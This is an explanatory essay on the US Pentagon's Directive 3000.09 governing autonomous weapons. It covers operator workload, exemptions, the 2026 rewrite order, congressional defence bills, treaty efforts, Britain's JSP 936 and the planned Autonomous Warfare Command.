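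If ten drones each request permission to attack every five minutes, their operator receives a request every 30 seconds on average. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, the operator has time to check only 13 of the 20 requests that arrive in ten minutes. The operator can let the other seven wait, refuse them, or approve them with less scrutiny. If the operator approves them, the records will list every attack as approved by a human, although some approvals were nominal. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and approvals made this way hardly seem to meet that requirement.

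If a drone needs consent to fire, an operator who is too overloaded to answer misses chances to attack, but if it fires unless somebody objects, as in the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, that operator allows attacks that nobody has examined. With 30 seconds to veto an attack and a check that takes 45 seconds, the drone would fire before the operator had finished checking even one target. Commanders may still be tempted to use a veto in a fast battle, since they could lose aircraft while waiting for consent.

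The main reply, which also underlies Australia's layered approach, is that people can exercise control earlier. A commander might authorise drones to attack only one kind of mobile air-defence radar, inside a box 20 kilometres across, for the next 30 minutes. Staff could spend hours checking the area for civilians and friendly forces. Their work would cover ten drones as easily as one, and the limits would still apply if an enemy jammed the link.

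The Patriot shootdowns partly support this reply. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world. Narrower criteria based on what Iraq had might have saved the Tornado. But the shootdowns also weaken the reply, because engineers had chosen the broad criteria in advance, with plenty of time to think. A limit on target type only works if the software can recognise the type reliably and the people who define it have anticipated what else might look similar.

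Limits on area and time can reduce the damage from such mistakes, because a drone that misidentifies something in an otherwise empty area is less likely to kill the wrong people. These limits work much better over open sea than in a town, where an ambulance could enter the area before the time limit expires.

An air force can use both methods and also limit how many decisions reach one person. The Predator system of 2006 did this by having the pilot attack with one aircraft while the other three watched. Drones could similarly hold fire whenever another request was already waiting. They would miss some targets, and the air force would need more operators if it wanted to attack faster.

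## Directive 3000.09: the US rule on autonomy in weapons and its rewrite

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's rule on how much a weapon may do without human control. It determines whether US forces may send a drone to attack within limits that a commander set in advance, and which officials must approve such a weapon first. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days. The Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to US policy.

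### Human judgment without a human in the loop

People often describe the directive as a rule that keeps a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves each attack. For example, a Defense Department official claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) permits autonomous weapon systems, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Most of them must pass two reviews by senior officials, but some are exempt. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

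The Pentagon has left "appropriate" undefined. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on where the weapon operates. Over empty sea, a commander might reasonably authorize a drone in advance to attack any missile boat it finds, whereas in a town somebody would need to check each target.

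In both cases a person judges the use of force, but at different times. The standard can therefore cover many kinds of weapon, but engineers can't test whether a weapon meets it until somebody specifies what the operator must know and how long the decision takes. The workload experiments suggest that an approval button is of little use if the operator has no time to look at the target.

### What a weapon can do and what it is for

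The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, and a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. A drone whose software could pick targets, but whose crews have orders always to pick them themselves, seems to fit both definitions. Tan gives Anduril's Altius drones as a possible example. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

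The senior reviews appear to depend more on intended use than on capability. A semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review unless it has a mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. This is practical, since a software change could probably turn many modern drones into autonomous weapons, and officials could not review them all. But a weapon that no senior official has examined can then have an unused ability to choose targets. Commanders need approval to use that ability, although a rule is easier to break in an emergency than a technical lock. The UN expert group's draft classifies weapons by capability, whatever their intended use, so it would treat the same drone more strictly.

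A semi-autonomous weapon can still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a class of targets, such as every tank of a given model.

The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it never applied to the Global Hawk. It also excludes mines, cyber weapons, munitions that an operator guides by hand or with a laser, and any system that isn't a weapon. That last exclusion has become the most contested, because it exempts software that helps staff decide what to attack.

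### Testing and the two reviews

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, including those exempt from senior review. The military must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and uses practical countermeasures. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for more instructions. Testers must look for "emergent behavior", which is undesigned behavior that arises when parts of a system interact. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI, and test the weapon again after later changes to make sure its safety features still work.

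This list is demanding, and the announced missile firings by Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) only begin to meet it, since a digital target doesn't jam radios or send out decoys. The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. NATO's airworthiness standard sets one for catastrophic failures, but the Pentagon asks only that officials reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

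An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. One of the three officials is different in the second review.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
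| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Trials have shown that the controls, training and tactics allow it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards work and somebody is monitoring for new problems |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The definitions of formal development and fielding allow a lot of work before either stage begins. Formal development starts at a decision called Milestone B in large programmes and after the preliminary design review in others, so companies can build and fly demonstrators before then. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments but includes sending a prototype to war. The Massed Modular Aircraft's contracts are exempt from many purchasing rules, but Directive 3000.09 still applies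 to them.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected opponents change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. The Pentagon provides no measure of how large a change that takes. For example, an engineer who retrains a neural network on a week of new radar data may change every weight without meaning to change what the network does. Reviewing every such update might require the three officials to approve dozens a year, while exempting them all could let the approved weapon gradually become a different one.

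### Exemptions and the waiver

The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons and three kinds of autonomous weapon from senior review. The first kind is a supervised weapon that defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks. The second is a supervised weapon that defends a deployed drone. The third is a weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would probably include jamming an enemy radar.

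All three exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment, so the weapon may not select people as targets, though there may be people inside the equipment it attacks. The first exemption seems meant for weapons like the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Pentagon has a good reason for this exemption, because nobody can study each missile in a salvo. Still, some of the best-documented deaths linked to automated target identification involve this type of weapon, which senior officials don't have to review.

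The exemption for defending drones could be the broadest. Unlike the one for bases and crewed vehicles, it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. If a CCA over enemy territory identified a crewed fighter as a threat and shot it down while an operator watched, the Air Force could call this defence of a deployed drone. A drone deep in enemy airspace will nearly always face some threat, so on that reading the exemption would cover much of air combat.

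The exemption also depends on supervision, meaning that the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can't do that. The drone would presumably have to hold fire until the link came back, even though it might most need to defend itself while the link is down.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver would not remove the duties to test the weapon and review its legality, because those appear in other parts of the directive.

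### Whether any weapon has needed the review

In 2019, nearly seven years after the first directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) linked the prospect of such decisions to Replicator, a programme to field cheap drones in large numbers. Tan found no reports in 2026 that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

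None of this shows whether officials have approved a weapon since 2019. They could have approved a secret one, or one that is still in development. The military could also have had autonomous weapons before 2019 despite the absence of reviews, since it could use defensive ones without a review. The main reason for that absence may be that commanders didn't want an offensive weapon that chose its own targets, or that designers made weapons that required an operator's approval and so didn't need a review.

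### A Reaper, a wingman and a hunter

The table applies the 2023 text to three drones. It assumes that none has a second, more autonomous mode.

| Drone | Who selects the target | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Reaper crew identifies a truck and guides a missile to it with a laser | The crew | Missile outside the directive; aircraft at most semi-autonomous | No |
| A fighter pilot designates an enemy aircraft, and a CCA decides how to approach and when to fire | The pilot | Semi-autonomous | No |
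| A commander sends a drone to attack any air-defence radar of a certain type in a 20-kilometre box | The drone | Autonomous | Both reviews, unless exempt or waived |

The Reaper is the clearest case of a drone that doesn't trigger a review, because its automatic flying doesn't select targets. A pod that picks out suspicious vehicles for the crew to look at wouldn't trigger a review either, as long as the crew still chose which vehicle to attack.

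The CCA case is also fairly simple when the pilot designates one aircraft and the drone tracks it continuously. It is less clear if the pilot designates a flight of four aircraft that then joins another four. If the drone can't tell them apart and attacks one of the eight at random, there is an even chance that the pilot never selected it. All eight may be lawful targets, but the drone has chosen one by itself. Tan raises a similar problem with tanks that scatter in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives, and asks the Pentagon to explain whether the drones could still hunt them one by one.

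The same doubt can arise with missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The Pentagon still calls such a missile semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the seeker switches on. In a crowded sky, whether other aircraft are also in view depends on how far they and the target have moved.

The drone hunting radars counts as autonomous, because "any radar of this type" is a class of targets. It would still be autonomous if an operator had 30 seconds to veto each attack, since it could fire without further input. The case is less clear if intelligence staff see three mobile radars in a valley in the morning and a commander orders the drone to attack those three. They look like a specific group, but the drone must work out that afternoon which vehicles they are. The commander's selection may still hold after an hour, but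 after a day it may amount to permission to attack whatever radar is there, and the directive doesn't specify when that change happens.

The hunting drone could pass the senior reviews, in which officials must check limits like the ones on its area and time of operation. So the directive doesn't prevent commanders from setting limits in advance and letting a drone attack within them, but acquiring a weapon that works that way usually requires permission.

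### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered it to review the directive every year after that.

It is hard to tell from the order whether he wanted looser rules. He complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. But he called for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. Controllable here means people can monitor and correct a system. He wanted the new directive to respect the chain of command, but did not say whether to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

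The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system that US forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This could directly affect drones such as the CCA, whose mission software may come from a different company than the aircraft. The software company would still need to fix its software quickly, so the Air Force would have to approve updates fast enough not to delay those fixes.

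No new text appears to have become public in the three months after the deadline, so nobody outside the government can tell what the update changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. NSPM-11 also provided for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which is separate from the directive. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release, and keeping the new one secret would make it much harder for Congress and allies to know what the Pentagon means by human judgment.

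Some senators were already worried about that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering, and had no answer when NOTUS published its report. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought it would be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

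### The 2026 defence bill

According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence policy act would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The draft would also spell out some of what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or stop it. The draft would also require fail-safes that allow manual control, enough data for the operator to monitor the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets.

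The committee would also create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the most useful part. Accident boards investigate crashes, but a drone that briefly selected an ambulance as a target before its operator corrected it did not crash. If ten units each saw one such mistake, none might think it important, but an analyst with all ten reports could find the common cause.

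Much of this resembles Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which the committee adopted. Kelly's bill would require fail-safes for manual control when an autonomous system is jammed. But jamming a drone may cut the link that manual control needs, so the drone would have to carry out the fail-safe by itself, such as by holding fire and flying home. The bill qualifies this requirement, and the duties on supervision and termination, with the words "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could then argue that its design made supervision inappropriate, which is close to the ambiguity the bill was supposed to remove.

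Kelly would also require the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to certify certain weapons before they are fielded, after an independent team has tried to jam and deceive them. The committee's version also relies on that office to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. However, Liang reported that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and a law requiring better evidence would achieve little if nobody had the money to check it.

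The draft would forbid the military to let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported. The second ban depends on the undefined word "appropriate". The background includes a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

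The House version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left more of the details to the department. This would let officials adapt the rules faster as the technology changed, but it would also let them decide how much the law required of them.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions, but Congress still had to pass it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The June draft therefore shows what the Senate committee wanted, and the negotiators could change or drop its rules on autonomy.

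### Clarify, extend, speed up or ban

Tan would keep the directive and make it clearer. He wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly an operator must define a target group, and where AI "agents" that plan and carry out several steps fit into the directive's categories. This would help crews and engineers with little downside. But Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, and a very precise definition may become outdated sooner than a vague one. Clearer wording also wouldn't stop a future defence secretary from rewriting the directive.

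The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has argued for extending the definition to targeting software. The war with Iran provides a good reason to do so. NOTUS reported that AI helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although each target may have received more thought than that because many people worked on them at once. But if software produces the list of targets and a busy officer approves it, the software may influence the choice of target as much as anything on board the drone. The United States also struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, an error that a review of the weapon alone would not have caught.

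It is hard to decide which software an extended review should cover, because targeting staff use maps, translation programs, image sorters and databases, all of which affect what they attack. If 50 such programs each had four significant updates a year, the three senior officials would face 200 reviews a year and would probably begin to approve them without much thought. An extension would work better if it covered only software that recommends specific targets, and if less senior people reviewed the routine updates.

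The Trump administration's priority is speed. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and the administration argues that rivals are fielding autonomous weapons with little concern for human oversight. Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Tan. Autonomous drones can also keep fighting when an enemy jams their link, unlike drones that need an operator's permission.

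There is little public evidence that the directive has slowed anything down. No weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, so the review can't have delayed any before then. The Air Force was slow to replace the Reaper because it closed a production line before it had a successor, not because of a dispute about autonomy. If officials begin to review many weapons, they could set deadlines without lowering the standard, and they can already waive the review in an emergency.

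The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty, and in 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. It would allow others under human supervision, with limits on their targets, area, duration and use, so the drone that hunts radars might remain legal in a small area away from civilians. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a binding treaty and objects to machines making any decisions about killing.

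A treaty could bind other countries, which neither an American directive nor an act of Congress can do. But the countries that refused to join would probably be those with the most advanced weapons, and inspectors would find it hard to check the rest. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of software that requires an operator's approval, and an engineer could change that line after the inspectors left. Supporters can reasonably reply that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines made those weapons less acceptable even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. However, mines are much easier to recognise than autonomous weapons.

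### The UN talks and Britain's JSP 936

Governments have discussed a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans particular weapons such as blinding lasers. The UN's leadership had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. But the members decide by consensus, and in November the United States and Russia blocked negotiations from starting. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did on landmines, but almost certainly without the countries that blocked them.

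That leaves national rules, which can differ a lot even between close allies. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a set of instructions for the whole ministry. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including software that only advises people, so it already covers much of what CSIS wants to add to the American directive. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

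The United States has three of the Pentagon's most senior officials review a narrow set of weapons. Britain reviews many more systems but spreads the work across the ministry. Britain is therefore more likely to examine a faulty program that recommends targets, while a drone that attacks targets by itself gets more senior attention in the United States. Because so many British officers are involved, they may also judge similar risks differently from one another.

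British policy is as vague as the US directive on the most difficult question, which is how much human involvement to require. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and whoever applies the policy decides what is appropriate. JSP 936 would apply if the Royal Air Force put target-recognition software on the Protector, which the aircraft's airworthiness certificate would not cover.

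### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon may also change who carries out these duties. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone work. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin work by 1 October.

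Owen West, who is setting up the command, took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the Massed Modular Aircraft competition. He and his deputy said the command's mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly, working with industry and the armed forces.

The law has to change before the Pentagon can create a new combatant command. The Senate committee's draft included a similar command, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would train forces, develop doctrine and make different systems work together. Other commands would use the drones in combat. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the new command would have "some test and evaluation authorities, and limited acquisition authorities". West wants to discuss wider powers with Congress by the end of December. He and his deputy wrote that Hegseth can delegate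 his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

There is a good case for putting one command in charge of military drones. At present the Air Force, Navy, Army and Marine Corps can each buy drones with different controls and repeat each other's tests. A single command could keep incident reports in one place, fix faults across the whole military and buy common software. Smaller units would then not need their own machine learning experts.

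It is less clear that the command should own large aircraft. A CCA has to fly with Air Force fighters, share their bases and follow orders from their pilots. If another headquarters chose its software, the pilots who had to trust the drone would have less say in how it behaved. The command could more easily take over small drones that every service uses in the same way. The Pentagon has not announced whether the CCA or the Massed Modular Aircraft would move to the command.

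*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had already created a portfolio manager for uncrewed systems in July, who reports directly to his office. If this manager buys a drone, the new command trains people to use it and the Air Force flies it, each could assume that another would notice if a software update made the drone less safe.

Directive 3000.09 currently gives that job to whoever develops and owns the weapon. The heads of the military services and of Special Operations Command must test their weapons, submit them for senior review and watch for changes that require more testing. The directive includes Special Operations Command because it can buy some of its own equipment, as a service does. If Autonomous Warfare Command receives similar powers, the Pentagon should include it too and specify which weapons it is responsible for.

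The new command would also need testers who don't depend on its commander. An organisation whose mission is to field drones quickly has a reason to accept weak evidence that they are ready, and a smaller DOT&E would be less able to challenge it. Unless the Pentagon reassigns these duties, the Air Force remains responsible for testing the CCA and the Massed Modular Aircraft, and for asking the three officials' permission if it wants either aircraft to choose its own targets.
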